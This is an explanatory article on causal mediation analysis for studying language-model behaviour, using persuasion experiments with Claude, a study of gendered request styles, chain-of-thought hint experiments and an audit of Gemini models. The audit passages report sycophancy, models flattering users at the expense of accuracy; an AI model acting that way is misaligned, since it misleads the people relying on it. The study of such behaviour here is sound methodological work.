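# Mediation analysis of linguistic variables as explanations of language model behaviour

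## The question mediation analysis answers

Mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for dividing the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Psychologists, epidemiologists and political scientists use it to study how a known effect comes about. For example, if a job-training course relieves depression, they may want to know how much of the relief comes from people finding work again. Researchers who study language models also use the method, and their intermediate variable is often a linguistic variable, which is a number that a program can compute from a text, such as its count of words, hedges ("maybe", "probably") or factual claims.

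An AI adviser might persuade more people than a human adviser does, and also write longer and more confident messages. A typical question for mediation analysis is whether the wording explains the difference in persuasion.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran an experiment that raises this question. They gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. During each question, most quiz takers chatted with a persuader who argued for one of the answers, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. The persuader was either another participant, who earned money when the quiz taker chose that answer, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with humans. Claude wrote about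 70 words per chat and the humans 14. Claude also used more maximizers, words such as "completely" and "totally" that take a claim to its limit, but fewer hedges and fewer boosters, words such as "deeply" that only strengthen a claim.

Participants were randomly assigned to talk to Claude or to a human, so we can conclude that the persuader caused the gap of 7.6 percentage points. We can't conclude that any particular difference in wording caused it, because the number of maximizers in a message was not randomly assigned. Claude's messages differ from human ones in maximizers and in many other ways at the same time, and any of these differences could be responsible.

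The evidence so far is also mixed. Liu and colleagues cautiously suggested that Claude's advantage may come from its tendency to make extremely confident claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared newer AI models with elite competitive debaters on British policy questions. The models moved people's attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. But the models used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders in the study, and adjusting for maximizers, boosters and hedges did not reduce their advantage. Adjusting for the number of fact-checkable claims reduced it to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero.

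### Three variables and three arrows

The treatment is what the researcher varies, here the identity of the persuader. The outcome is what the researcher wants to explain, here whether the quiz taker gives the answer the persuader argued for. The mediator is a variable that the treatment changes and that then changes the outcome.

A mediation diagram has three arrows. One runs from the treatment to the mediator, another from the mediator to the outcome, and a third straight from the treatment to the outcome. The third arrow represents all of the treatment's "direct" influence, which means only that this influence bypasses the mediator in the diagram. It may well pass through other variables that nobody measured.

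For a variable to mediate an effect, the treatment must change the variable, and the variable must affect the outcome. In the quiz experiment, Claude hedged less than the humans did, but hedging did not predict whether people complied. Positive emotional tone did predict compliance, but Claude's messages were no more positive than the humans'. Each variable meets only one condition, so neither seems to explain Claude's advantage.

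Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, require that a mediator come after the treatment and before the outcome, but otherwise leave the choice of mediator to the scientific theory at issue. They give the example of a child who receives a live flu vaccine. A virologist would name the child's antibodies as the mediator, while a social scientist might name the consent form that the parents signed, since reading about the risks could put them off the second dose. Both choices are legitimate. Similarly, a researcher studying persuasive messages has to decide before analysing the data whether to count maximizers or factual claims, because no calculation can settle which is right.

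### Four effects

The modern definitions use potential outcomes, the values a variable would take under each possible treatment, including treatments that never took place. Here, T = 1 when the persuader is Claude and T = 0 when the persuader is human.

M(t) is the value the mediator would take under treatment t. If the mediator is the number of maximizers, M(1) is the number a given quiz taker would read if the persuader were Claude, and M(0) is the number the same quiz taker would read if the persuader were human.

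Y(t,m) is the outcome under treatment t when the mediator has the value m.

Putting one inside the other gives Y(t,M(t')), the outcome under treatment t when the mediator takes the value it would have had under treatment t', which may differ from t. Y(1,M(1)) is the ordinary case in which a quiz taker responds to Claude writing as usual. Y(1,M(0)) is a hybrid, the response the quiz taker would give if Claude wrote as usual except that its messages contained only as many maximizers as the human's would have.

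Each of these values belongs to a single person. The effects are averages over everybody, which the letter E denotes.

| Effect | Formula | Meaning in the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1,M(1)) − Y(0,M(0))] | The whole change from swapping the human for Claude |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1,M(0)) − Y(0,M(0))] | The change from swapping in Claude while maximizers stay at the human's level |
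| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(1,M(1)) − Y(1,M(0))] | The change from letting Claude's maximizers rise from the human's level to its own |
| Controlled direct effect at m | E[Y(1,m) − Y(0,m)] | The change from swapping in Claude when every message contains exactly m maximizers |

Imai and colleagues point out that the notation Y(t,m) makes sense only if the outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how the mediator came to have that value. This is a strong assumption for text, because a writer can reduce a message to two maximizers by deleting words, replacing them with milder ones or rewriting whole sentences, and a reader may respond differently to each result.

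### An invented example

Suppose average compliance is 68% when Claude writes normally, so Y(1,M(1)) = 68, and 60% with a human persuader, so Y(0,M(0)) = 60. Suppose also that if we could make Claude use maximizers only as often as the human would, compliance would be 65%, so Y(1,M(0)) = 65.

The total effect is 68 − 60 = 8 percentage points. The natural direct effect is 65 − 60 = 5, and the natural indirect effect is 68 − 65 = 3. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the hybrid value of 65 is added in one and subtracted in the other. The proportion mediated is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, 3/8 or 37.5%. Maximizers would then account for a bit over a third of Claude's advantage, and something else about Claude for the rest.

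A second hybrid, Y(0,M(1)), can give a different answer. It is compliance with a human persuader who uses as many maximizers as Claude would. If it is 61, raising the human's use of maximizers to Claude's level increases compliance by only 1 point, whereas reducing Claude's use to the human level lowered it by 3. This happens if maximizers work better in Claude's messages than in human ones, perhaps because a longer argument surrounds them. Calculated this way, the proportion mediated is 1/8, or 12.5%.

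Both numbers are correct, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) explains how they fit together. Of the 8 points, 5 are direct, 1 is indirect, and 2 are joint, arising only when Claude and its maximizers occur together. The formulas in the table count the joint points as indirect, which gives 5 direct and 3 indirect, while the opposite convention counts them as direct, for 7 and 1. If maximizers worked equally well for both persuaders, Y(0,M(1)) would be 63, the joint part would be zero and the two conventions would agree.

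Published studies do not all follow the same convention. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) measures both effects from the untreated state, which is the human in the example. This gives a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of 1, which together are 2 points less than the total. Under Pearl's definitions, the two effects add up to the total when the model is linear, with no such joint part. Anyone comparing proportions across papers has to check which indirect effect is in the numerator.

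The controlled direct effect can differ from the natural direct effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which causes headaches, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug on this patient is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. The controlled direct effect is not zero if a doctor fixes the aspirin at some positive dose.

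The two effects suit different decisions. A regulator planning to ban maximizers from all persuasive chat, by humans or machines, would want the controlled direct effect at m = 0. A developer planning to train Claude to use them only as often as the people it replaces do would want the natural direct effect. Pearl's example is a drug company that hopes to eliminate the headaches its drug causes and wants to know whether the drug would still work in a population whose aspirin use varies from person to person.

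Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not, in general, leave an indirect effect. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of problems in causal inference, explains that the remainder can differ from zero even when the treatment does not change the mediator. In a variant of the earlier example, Claude and the humans both use exactly two maximizers per chat, with compliance still at 68% and 60%. Removing the maximizers from everyone lowers Claude's compliance to 64% and leaves the humans' at 60%. The controlled direct effect at zero maximizers is then 4 points, and subtracting it from the total effect of 8 points leaves another 4. But the persuaders never differed in maximizers, so none of Claude's advantage can have passed through them, and the natural indirect effect is correctly zero.

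The natural effects depend on a quantity, Y(1,M(0)), that nobody can observe in a person. To observe it for one quiz taker, a researcher would have to know how many maximizers a human persuader would have used with that quiz taker, who has already spent the session talking to Claude. Steen and Vansteelandt stress that no experimental design removes this difficulty, because the quantity combines two mutually exclusive treatments. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that some statisticians are uncomfortable drawing any inferences about such quantities. Researchers who do so must rely on assumptions, including that no unmeasured variable influences both the wording and the outcome.

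### Where the outcome lies

The difficulty of this analysis depends a good deal on what the outcome is. In research on language models, the outcome can be a human reader's response, another property of the same text, or something the model produces later.

In the persuasion experiments, the outcome is a reader's choice, which clearly comes after the text. Each reader has one conversation, which changes them, so researchers cannot return that reader to their earlier state and try another wording. Every estimate of the hybrid outcome therefore depends on comparing people who read different texts.

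Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, measured both the mediators and the outcomes in the same text, the model's response. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One style contained more hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), words like "we" and "our", and adjectives like "lovely", which linguists have found more often in women's language. The other style avoided them. Requests with these features got plainer and less formal responses. One simple explanation is that the model might copy the features into its response, where they might themselves change the scores for length and readability. To test this, the researchers used the style of the request as the treatment, the counts of these features in the response as mediators, and the response's length and complexity as outcomes.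 They found only partial mediation, and for few of the outcomes.

Here the order of events is no longer clear, because a response acquires its hedges and its length together. In GPT-4's emails, the four counts jointly accounted for 34% of the variation in word count and less than 1% of the variation in readability. The larger figure is less convincing because a long email has room for more hedges and more uses of "we", so length could easily be affecting the counts. Both figures also describe variation among responses in general, not the share of the gap between the two styles that the counts mediate.

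When the outcome is the model's own later output, researchers can produce the hybrid rather than only imagine it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) studied the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. They put a hint before a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. The hinted option was always one the model had not chosen without the hint. The hint is the treatment, the chain of thought is the mediator, and the outcome is the probability the model gives to the hinted option.

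Call the question without the hint x and the question with it x_h. Let c be the reasoning that the model writes without the hint, c_h the reasoning that it writes with it, and p the probability of the hinted option. Zaman and Srivastava then compute:

- natural direct effect = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]
- natural indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)]

To measure the direct effect, they add the hint but give the model the reasoning it wrote without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, they leave out the hint but give the model the reasoning it wrote with the hint. The term p(x_h, c) is the same as Y(1,M(0)), and obtaining it takes one more run of the model. The indirect effect is Pearl's version, which uses p(x, c_h), or Y(0,M(1)), so the two effects need not add up to the total. The mediator is now a whole passage of text rather than a single number computed from one, so a large indirect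 effect shows that the passage matters but not which of its features do.

### From path coefficients to counterfactuals

The geneticist Sewall Wright developed path analysis, a method of tracing an effect along a route, from around 1918. Wright drew variables as boxes, joined them with arrows, gave each arrow a coefficient and multiplied the coefficients along a route to find how much that route contributed. In 1957 the statistician William Cochran discussed whether soil fumigants that raise the yield of oats do so by killing eelworms. Cochran thought that statistical adjustment might help answer such questions, but warned that the resulting averages can be misleading.

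Psychologists began using the method widely after 1986, when the social psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published a procedure for it. The researcher first shows that the treatment predicts both the outcome and the mediator. The researcher then puts the treatment and mediator into one regression and checks that the mediator predicts the outcome and that the treatment's coefficient is smaller than it was without the mediator. By 2010 the article had more than 17,000 citations, according to Imai and colleagues.

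In this tradition the indirect effect was defined only through the regression equations, either as a product of two coefficients or as the total effect minus the direct effect. This works for linear equations but doesn't extend to nonlinear ones, and Pearl explains why a more general definition was hard to find. One can isolate a direct effect by holding the mediator constant, but isolating an indirect effect would require disabling the arrow that runs straight from treatment to outcome, and there is no variable on that arrow to hold constant. As late as 2000, Pearl had treated the indirect effect as a concept without operational meaning.

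A solution began in epidemiology in 1992, when James Robins and Sander Greenland defined direct and indirect effects through hybrid outcomes of the form Y(t,M(t')), which they called "pure" and "total" effects. Pearl adopted the approach in 2001, renamed the effects "natural", and tied them to causal diagrams. In Pearl's account, one finds the indirect effect of the drug by withholding it and giving each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken while on the drug. No variable on the direct path has to be held fixed, because the patients don't take the drug.

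Imai and colleagues then stated conditions under which the average natural effects can be estimated from data. They proved that Baron and Kenny's regression estimate is a special case, valid if those conditions hold and the equations are linear, and gave a way to calculate how much a hidden common cause could change the result. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the framework to language models, with neurons and attention heads as mediators. They noticed that a researcher can run the same model on the same input under as many conditions as the analysis needs, an advantage that Zaman and Srivastava later used with written reasoning.

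The definitions don't depend on any regression. Steen and Vansteelandt call them "model-free" because the direct and indirect effects combine to give the total effect whatever the shape of the relationships and whatever the scale. On the ratio scale, the invented example has a direct effect of 65/60 (about 1.083) and an indirect effect of 68/65 (about 1.046), which multiply to give the total effect of 68/60 (about 1.133). This is useful for an outcome such as compliance, where each answer is a yes or a no and a straight line fits poorly.

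More importantly, the change meant that a regression estimate of the indirect effect could be wrong. Under the older usage, the indirect effect was by definition the product of the two coefficients, and researchers only had to test whether it differed significantly from zero. Under the newer usage, the product is an estimate of E[Y(1,M(1)) − Y(1,M(0))]. This estimate can be precise and highly significant but still far from the true value, for instance if the persuader who writes "totally" more often also argues better.

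## Turning generated text into numbers

A mediation analysis needs a number for each mediator in every text. Researchers get it by matching words against a list, applying a readability formula, counting claims or asking another language model for a rating. All of these methods produce errors, which can make a real indirect effect look smaller or make one appear where none exists.

### Word lists and readability formulas

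The simplest method is to have a program count the matches between a text and a word list. Van Koevering and Field counted hedges this way in their study of gendered requests. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a widely used commercial program, does the same for many psychological categories and usually divides each count by the length of the text. A positive-emotion score of 4.20 means 4.20% of the words in the text are on the positive-emotion list.

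Word lists ignore context. *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025) gives the example of "This is not good", which LIWC counts as positive emotion because "good" is on its list. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) adds that LIWC cannot model the structure of turns in a conversation. A word list also counts "maybe" as a hedge when an AI assistant is advising a user to replace the word with a firm date.

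Simple rules fix some of this. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of grievance in online posts, tests a dictionary that gives a match less weight if a sign of negation, quotation or condemnation appears within 48 characters. The dictionary would still give full weight to a threat that a writer repeats without marking it as a quotation and condemns only two sentences later.

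Readability formulas take in even less. The readability expert Rudolf Flesch published the best-known one in 1948:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher Flesch reading ease scores mean easier text. The later Flesch–Kincaid formula combines the same two ratios, words per sentence and syllables per word, with different weights to give an American school grade, so a study that finds an effect on both measures has found something close to a single effect. Shuffling the words within each sentence leaves both scores unchanged. Language models often produce headings and bullet points, which often lack full stops, and a program may read ten bullets as one very long sentence.

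Some measures depend on text length. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, tends to fall as a text gets longer because words like "the" recur. Van Koevering and Field treat a high ratio as a sign of sophistication. GPT-4's emails had a higher ratio when the request was written in the style associated with women, but those emails were also shorter, which could explain the entire difference.

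Their score for confident language has a similar problem. It is 100 × confident / (confident + tentative + 1), where "confident" and "tentative" are word counts. A text with two confident words and one tentative word scores 50. A text ten times as long in the same style, with 20 confident words and 10 tentative ones, scores about 65.

### Claims, and language models as coders

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Despite its name, it is a total, so it tends to grow with the length of the conversation. Deciding what counts as one claim is difficult. "The scheme cost £40 million, twice the forecast, and closed within a year" could be one claim or three. Coders with different rules will get different totals, especially for writers who pack many facts into a sentence. False claims also count as much as true ones unless someone checks their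 accuracy.

A language model can do this counting, or rate a text for qualities that no list captures, such as flattery. Given the text and instructions, it returns a label or a score. It can handle negation and quotation, but its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a list. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that choosing a model as coder means choosing a pattern of errors, which will bias the results if it is correlated with the treatment. The danger is clearest when the coder comes from the same family as the model that wrote the texts. If training has led a model to treat "What a great question!" as ordinary politeness, it may both write the phrase often and fail to label it as flattery.

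### Counts, densities and units

The direction of an effect can depend on whether a variable is measured as a count or a density. In the quiz experiment of Liu and colleagues, human persuaders wrote about 14 words per chat and Claude about 70. Suppose a typical human chat contained one hedge and a typical Claude chat two. Claude would then hedge twice as much by count but less than half as often per hundred words (2.9 hedges, compared with 7.1 for the human).

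Whether to use the number of hedges or their density depends on how the researcher thinks readers respond. The count is the natural mediator if each hedge gives readers another reason for doubt, but density fits better if they form an impression of the writer's general tone. However, densities are unstable in short texts. A single "maybe" in a 14-word chat message raises the score from 0 to 7.1 hedges per 100 words, so the human messages would have much noisier scores than Claude's.

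The researcher also has to choose whether the unit is the message, the conversation, the person or a larger group. In the quiz, each question had its own chat and its own answer, so the conversation is a natural unit. But a total over a whole conversation includes messages that the persuader wrote after seeing the reader's replies. Persuaders may stop arguing once the reader agrees, which would make the most successful conversations short, with few claims. The outcome would then affect the mediator. Counting only the claims in the opening message avoids this problem but ignores most of the text.

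Using smaller units doesn't remove the problem. *Text as Causal Mediators* (2021) proposes a design for studying whether an advocate's gender affects how often US Supreme Court justices interrupt, with aspects of the advocate's language as mediators. An analyst could check whether an interruption followed each utterance. But an advocate whom the justices have already interrupted five times may speak differently as a result. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that features such as empathy or incivility are mediators in relation to what the experimenter assigned, but another researcher may study them as the cause.

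An analysis needs to account for groups of related responses even when its unit is a single response. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, audited eight Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. The audit covers 8,830 responses to only 350 different prompts, and responses to the same prompt resemble each other. Keough calculates that the 8,830 responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, which makes the published confidence intervals roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

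### What random error does

Suppose the treatment T raises the mediator M by a units, each unit of M raises the outcome by b, and the direct effect is c′. In a linear model the indirect effect is ab and the total effect is c′ + ab. The researcher doesn't observe M, only a score W = M + U, where U is random error unrelated to anything else. Define

λ = Var(M | T) / (Var(M | T) + Var(U))

Here Var(M | T) is the variance of the true mediator among texts that received the same treatment, and λ is the share of the variance in scores that is real. A regression of the outcome on T and W then gives, in large samples:

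- estimated indirect effect = λab
- estimated direct effect = c′ + (1 − λ)ab

Random coding errors don't affect the estimate of a, because they average out when we compare two group means. They weaken the apparent link between mediator and outcome, because the texts with the highest scores are partly those that the coder overcounted. The part of the effect no longer attributed to the mediator shifts to the treatment's coefficient, and the total effect stays the same.

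Suppose an AI persuader makes 4 more claims per conversation than a human, each claim adds 1.5 percentage points to compliance, and the direct effect is 2 points. The total effect is 8 points, of which 6 are indirect. The true number of claims has a variance of 4 among conversations with the same kind of persuader.

| Variance of the counting error | λ | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated direct effect | Estimated proportion mediated |
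|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 1/3 | 2 | 6 | 25% |

A bigger sample doesn't help. It only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

A coder's scores can also be more reliable in a validation study that pools all the conversations than in the mediation analysis. If half the conversations in the middle row are with the AI, the difference of 4 claims between the two kinds of persuader adds 4 to the pooled variance. The true variance is then 8 and the error variance is still 2, so true variance makes up 80% of the variance in scores. But the regression estimates b from differences within each treatment group, where true variance makes up only two thirds. The pooled figure is higher because it includes the difference between AI and human text, which is easy for the coder to detect but does not help to estimate b.

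The same thing happens with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a message contains a hedge. According to *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (2024), earlier work has shown that mislabelling at random leads researchers to underestimate the natural indirect effect and overestimate the direct one. In a trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, *Measurement error, time lag, unmeasured confounding* found that correcting for error in the mediator was important, perhaps more so than allowing for unmeasured confounding. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that methodologists have written far less about this error than about confounding.

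Full mediation will therefore usually look partial. If the whole effect runs through the mediator (c′ = 0), the estimated direct effect is still (1 − λ)ab.

### Errors that go along with the treatment or the outcome

Random error in a single mediator biases estimates in a known direction, but systematic error can bias them in either direction. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case where a model-generated score is δ/2 too high for one of two equal-sized groups and δ/2 too low for the other. The errors average zero over the whole sample, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ.

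If the coder in the example above makes no random errors but finds half a claim too many in each AI conversation and half a claim too few in each human one, the estimate of a is 5 instead of 4. The indirect effect becomes 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 points and the direct effect 0.5, so the proportion mediated rises from 75% to 94%.

Errors that the mediator and the outcome share are worse, because they can produce an indirect effect out of nothing. This can't easily happen when the outcome is a reader's choice, which the reader makes without consulting the coder. It can happen when one language model scores both variables. Let V be the error in the outcome. The estimated effect of the mediator on the outcome is then

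(b × Var(M | T) + Cov(U,V)) / (Var(M | T) + Var(U))

Suppose a model counts the claims in each text and rates its persuasiveness out of 100, and that claims have no effect on persuasiveness, so b = 0. If the true claim counts have a variance of 4, the counting errors have a variance of 2, and the errors in the two measures have a covariance of 3, the estimate of b is 3/6 = 0.5 points per claim. Multiplied by the 4 extra claims, this gives a spurious indirect effect of 2 points. The errors will covary in this way if a favourable overall assessment of some texts inflates both their claim counts and their persuasiveness ratings.

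The Gemini audit shows how hard it is to rule out such errors. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored each response three times, from 1 to 5, for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. In a sample of 1,200 responses, longer responses tended to have higher sycophancy scores, with a rank correlation of 0.178. The correlation was stronger for some categories of prompt, reaching 0.548 where users claimed expertise to press a false statement and 0.510 where they asked for help with something unethical.

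Keough offers two explanations and can't choose between them. The judge may give higher scores to longer text, or long responses may contain more flattery because praise adds words. When users demanded praise for their own brilliance, the correlation between length and score was −0.163, because the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive. This is evidence against the judge responding only to length. But a judge with a moderate length bias could produce the whole pattern if flattery is sometimes long and sometimes short.

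The difference between a judge's score and sycophancy itself matters for mediation. A short system instruction to put truth above agreement cut the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16. Suppose a researcher tests whether the instruction works by making responses shorter. If it does shorten them, and the judge gives shorter responses lower scores because of a length bias, the analysis would correctly find an indirect effect on the score, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude that shortening a response makes it less sycophantic.

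The judge also gave all three scores in a single pass, so one score could have influenced the others. Its scores for sycophancy and untruthfulness had a correlation of 0.40, which Keough therefore describes as a pattern in one evaluator's judgments and not as an established fact about the responses. On 73 responses that people also rated, the correlation between sycophancy and compliance was 0.71 in the human scores and 0.07 in the judge's. The human scores are themselves weak evidence, because the five raters included Keough and three family members, but a mediation analysis with these two variables would give very different results depending on whose scores it used.

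There was little sign that the Gemini judge favoured models from its own family. It scored responses as 0.34 points more sycophantic on average than DeepSeek V3 did, and was slightly harsher on its own generation of models than on the others.

### Checking and correcting the scores

Researchers can test a coder against human labels, provided they test the measure they will use in the analysis. Keough's judge agreed well with people on whether a response had refused or complied (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but its sycophancy ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with theirs. The kappa therefore doesn't show that the sycophancy score is reliable enough to use in a regression.

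Human labels can also correct the estimates. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that uncorrected regressions on model-made labels showed an effect in 30–38% of cases where none existed, instead of the intended 5%. One correction method restored the 5% rate with as few as 100 human labels. But a regression on the human labels alone gave the best balance between false alarms and missed or reversed effects. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5–10% of the texts.

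*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) warns that a simple random sample of texts to label may contain almost none of the cases that the coder missed. It also warns that people label texts differently when they know the outcome, so in a persuasion study, the people counting claims shouldn't know which readers changed their minds.

A second measurement can help when there are no human labels. If W₁ and W₂ are two scores of the same text with independent errors, and M and T are otherwise unconfounded with the outcome, then Cov(W₂,Y | T) / Cov(W₂,W₁ | T) recovers the mediator's effect. This works because the random errors drop out of both covariances. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) builds a correction on this idea, known as instrumental variables, and stresses that the errors must be independent.

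Two scores from the same model probably don't have independent errors. Keough had three more models score the 1,200 responses and found that about a third of the variation in scores was noise. Roughly half of that noise came from differences between the models, including how they reacted to particular responses. Averaging repeated scores from one model reduces only the other half. Errors from different models should be more independent, but the models can still share a bias, such as favouring longer responses.

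### When mediator and outcome come from the same response

Van Koevering and Field avoided model-made labels in their main analysis, but their mediators and outcomes are both calculated from the same piece of text. Of their 427 requests, 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. In one rewrite in the style associated with women, GPT-4 turned a plain request for a visa letter into a question about whether the model could "possibly help us out". Reviewers judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites kept the original task. They also found the women's-style requests less realistic (3.35 out of 5, against 4.33), so the two versions differ in more than gendered features.

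The researchers sent the requests to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model. Across models, requests in the women's style tended to get text that had shorter words and scored as easier to read, especially in emails and job applications. The differences were modest: in a follow-up experiment that added a name for the sign-off, they were about 1.7 points of Reading Ease for emails and 3.6 for job applications, and the name itself made no difference.

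The mediation test used only GPT-4's responses. Some of the four features (hedges, tag questions, collective words and expressive adjectives) carried over from the requests to the responses. Emails averaged 1.52 hedges when the request was in the women's style and 1.01 when it was in the men's style. In job applications, all four features were more common for the women's style. In resignation letters, none differed significantly.

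Van Koevering and Field re-estimated the effects on 2,000 bootstrap resamples, which are random redraws of the data. But they report no indirect effects or confidence intervals, in either the main text or the appendix, to support their finding of partial mediation. They instead report R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the four counts jointly account for, which is 34% for email length.

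R² is not an indirect effect, and the two can come apart completely. The resignation letters come close to showing this. The four counts account for 23% of the variation in their length, although the style of the request had no detectable effect on any of the counts. If the treatment doesn't change the mediator, nothing can pass through it, whatever the R². (With only 54 letters, four columns of random numbers would also account for 7.5% on average.)

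Mediation can also be complete when R² is low. Suppose the women's style adds 2 hedges to a response, each hedge raises Reading Ease by 1 point, and the style has no direct effect, so hedges mediate the whole effect. If hedges have a variance of 1 within each style, their total variance is 2, and if everything else that affects readability has a variance of 144, R² is 2/146, or 1.4%.

The published numbers allow a guess about direction. Emails for women's-style requests had more hedges but fewer words. If emails with more hedges tend to be longer, as expected of raw counts, the carried-over hedges would predict longer emails and so could not explain why these were shorter. Dividing the counts by length would not help, because the outcome would then be part of the mediator. If every email had two hedges, the shortest emails would have the highest hedge density, and hedging would be associated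 with shorter emails in a regression.

Van Koevering and Field reason that anything less than full mediation suggests the model adjusts its whole register rather than merely echoing the features. This may well be true, but the test is biased towards that conclusion, because pattern matching miscounts hedges and random miscounting makes full mediation look partial.

Part of any effect of hedges on readability follows directly from the readability formula. A response of 200 words, 10 sentences and 300 syllables has a Reading Ease of 59.6. Deleting "perhaps" three times leaves 197 words and 294 syllables and raises the score to 60.6. At about 0.3 points per "perhaps", the extra half a hedge in the women's-style emails would lower their readability by less than 0.2 points, but these emails were easier to read.

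The other part would be an effect on the writing. A language model produces text one piece at a time, each depending on what came before, so an early "perhaps" could lead it to continue in a plainer style. This is a causal question with a clear order of events, but researchers can't answer it with counts over the whole response, because those mix hedges that came before a simple sentence with hedges that came after. A researcher could count hedges in the first paragraph and measure readability in the rest. Even then, the request alone may have led the model to write in a casual register, which would explain both the early hedges and the later simplicity.

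## Path models with one mediator and with several

Once every text has a score, researchers usually estimate the indirect effect with a path model. This is a set of regression equations, one for each mediator and one for the outcome. With a single mediator there are two:

M = i + aT + e

Y = j + c′T + bM + u

In the quiz experiment of Liu and colleagues, T again stands for the persuader, M might be the number of words the persuader wrote, and Y is how often the quiz taker complied. The letters i and j are intercepts, and e and u are whatever the equations leave unexplained.

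The coefficient a is the average difference in the mediator between Claude and the human persuaders. b is the change in the outcome that goes with one more unit of the mediator among people who had the same kind of persuader. c′ is the difference in the outcome between Claude and the human persuaders that remains when the mediator is equal.

### Why the indirect effect is a times b

*SEM-Based Methods to Form Confidence Intervals for Indirect Effect* derives the result by putting the first equation into the second:

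Y = (j + bi) + (c′ + ab)T + (be + u)

The coefficient of T is now the total effect, which has two parts. Changing the persuader changes the outcome by c′ with the mediator held fixed. It also changes the mediator by a units, each of which changes the outcome by b.

The potential-outcome definitions give the same answer. The natural indirect effect compares Y(1,M(1)) with Y(1,M(0)). The persuader is Claude in both, so c′ cancels and the difference is b times the change in the mediator, or ab on average. Holding the persuader fixed as human also gives ab. These results assume that b is the causal effect of the mediator, which random assignment of the persuader doesn't guarantee.

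The sign of the indirect effect depends on the signs of both a and b. Claude hedged less than the humans, so a is negative for hedges. If hedging made people less likely to comply, b would be negative too, and the indirect effect would be positive.

A researcher can also regress Y on T alone and call the coefficient c. With ordinary least squares and the same participants in every regression, c = c′ + ab exactly. *Robust and Efficient Mediation Analysis via Huber Loss* points out that ab and c − c′ generally differ under other fitting methods, such as those that reduce the influence of outliers. Readers can use the equality to check published results. If c′ and ab don't add up to c, the numbers came from different participants, scores or methods.

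### The quiz experiment as a path model

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans in February 2025, of whom 888 took the quiz and the rest acted as persuaders. Each quiz taker answered trivia questions, questions with one real and one invented option (is the longest river in South America the Amazon or the Oiticica?), and forecasting questions about the following two weeks. Participants received £5 and could win a £10 bonus, quiz takers for accuracy and persuaders for persuasiveness.

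The outcome was each person's compliance rate, the percentage of answers that matched the persuader's goal (on average 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders). The researchers considered five mediators: total words, emotional tone, and the number of hedges, boosters and maximizers per 100 words. They first fitted a separate model for each mediator.

| Mediator | a | b | ab, in percentage points | 95% bootstrap interval |
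|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total words | 622.31 | 0.011 | 6.54 | −0.02 to 12.20 |
| Maximizers per 100 words | 0.15 | 10.40 | 1.53 | 0.77 to 2.77 |
| Boosters per 100 words | −0.46 | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.77 to 0.94 |
| Hedges per 100 words | −0.60 | 0.67 | −0.41 | −1.19 to 0.32 |
| Emotional tone | −0.02 | 9.24 | −0.15 | −0.52 to 0.11 |

(The products differ slightly from a × b as printed because Liu and colleagues rounded the coefficients.)

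Claude wrote about 622 more words than a human over the whole quiz, and each extra 100 words went with about one more point of compliance, so the indirect effect through length is about 6.5 points. For maximizers, b is very large because it is the difference in compliance that goes with one extra maximizer per 100 words, while Claude used only 0.15 more per 100 words than the humans. Claude wrote roughly 700 words per quiz, so this comes to about one extra "totally" or "completely" in ten conversations. It would be surprising if that one word alone produced the indirect effect of 1.5 points.

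The total effect in these models differs from the 7.6 points of the main comparison, and is 8.81 points in the models without emotional tone. Liu and colleagues report the same gap under an alternative scoring of the forecasting questions, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified which way the persuader had been arguing and compliance was 58.7% with humans and 67.5% with Claude. The mediation models therefore appear to use that scoring.

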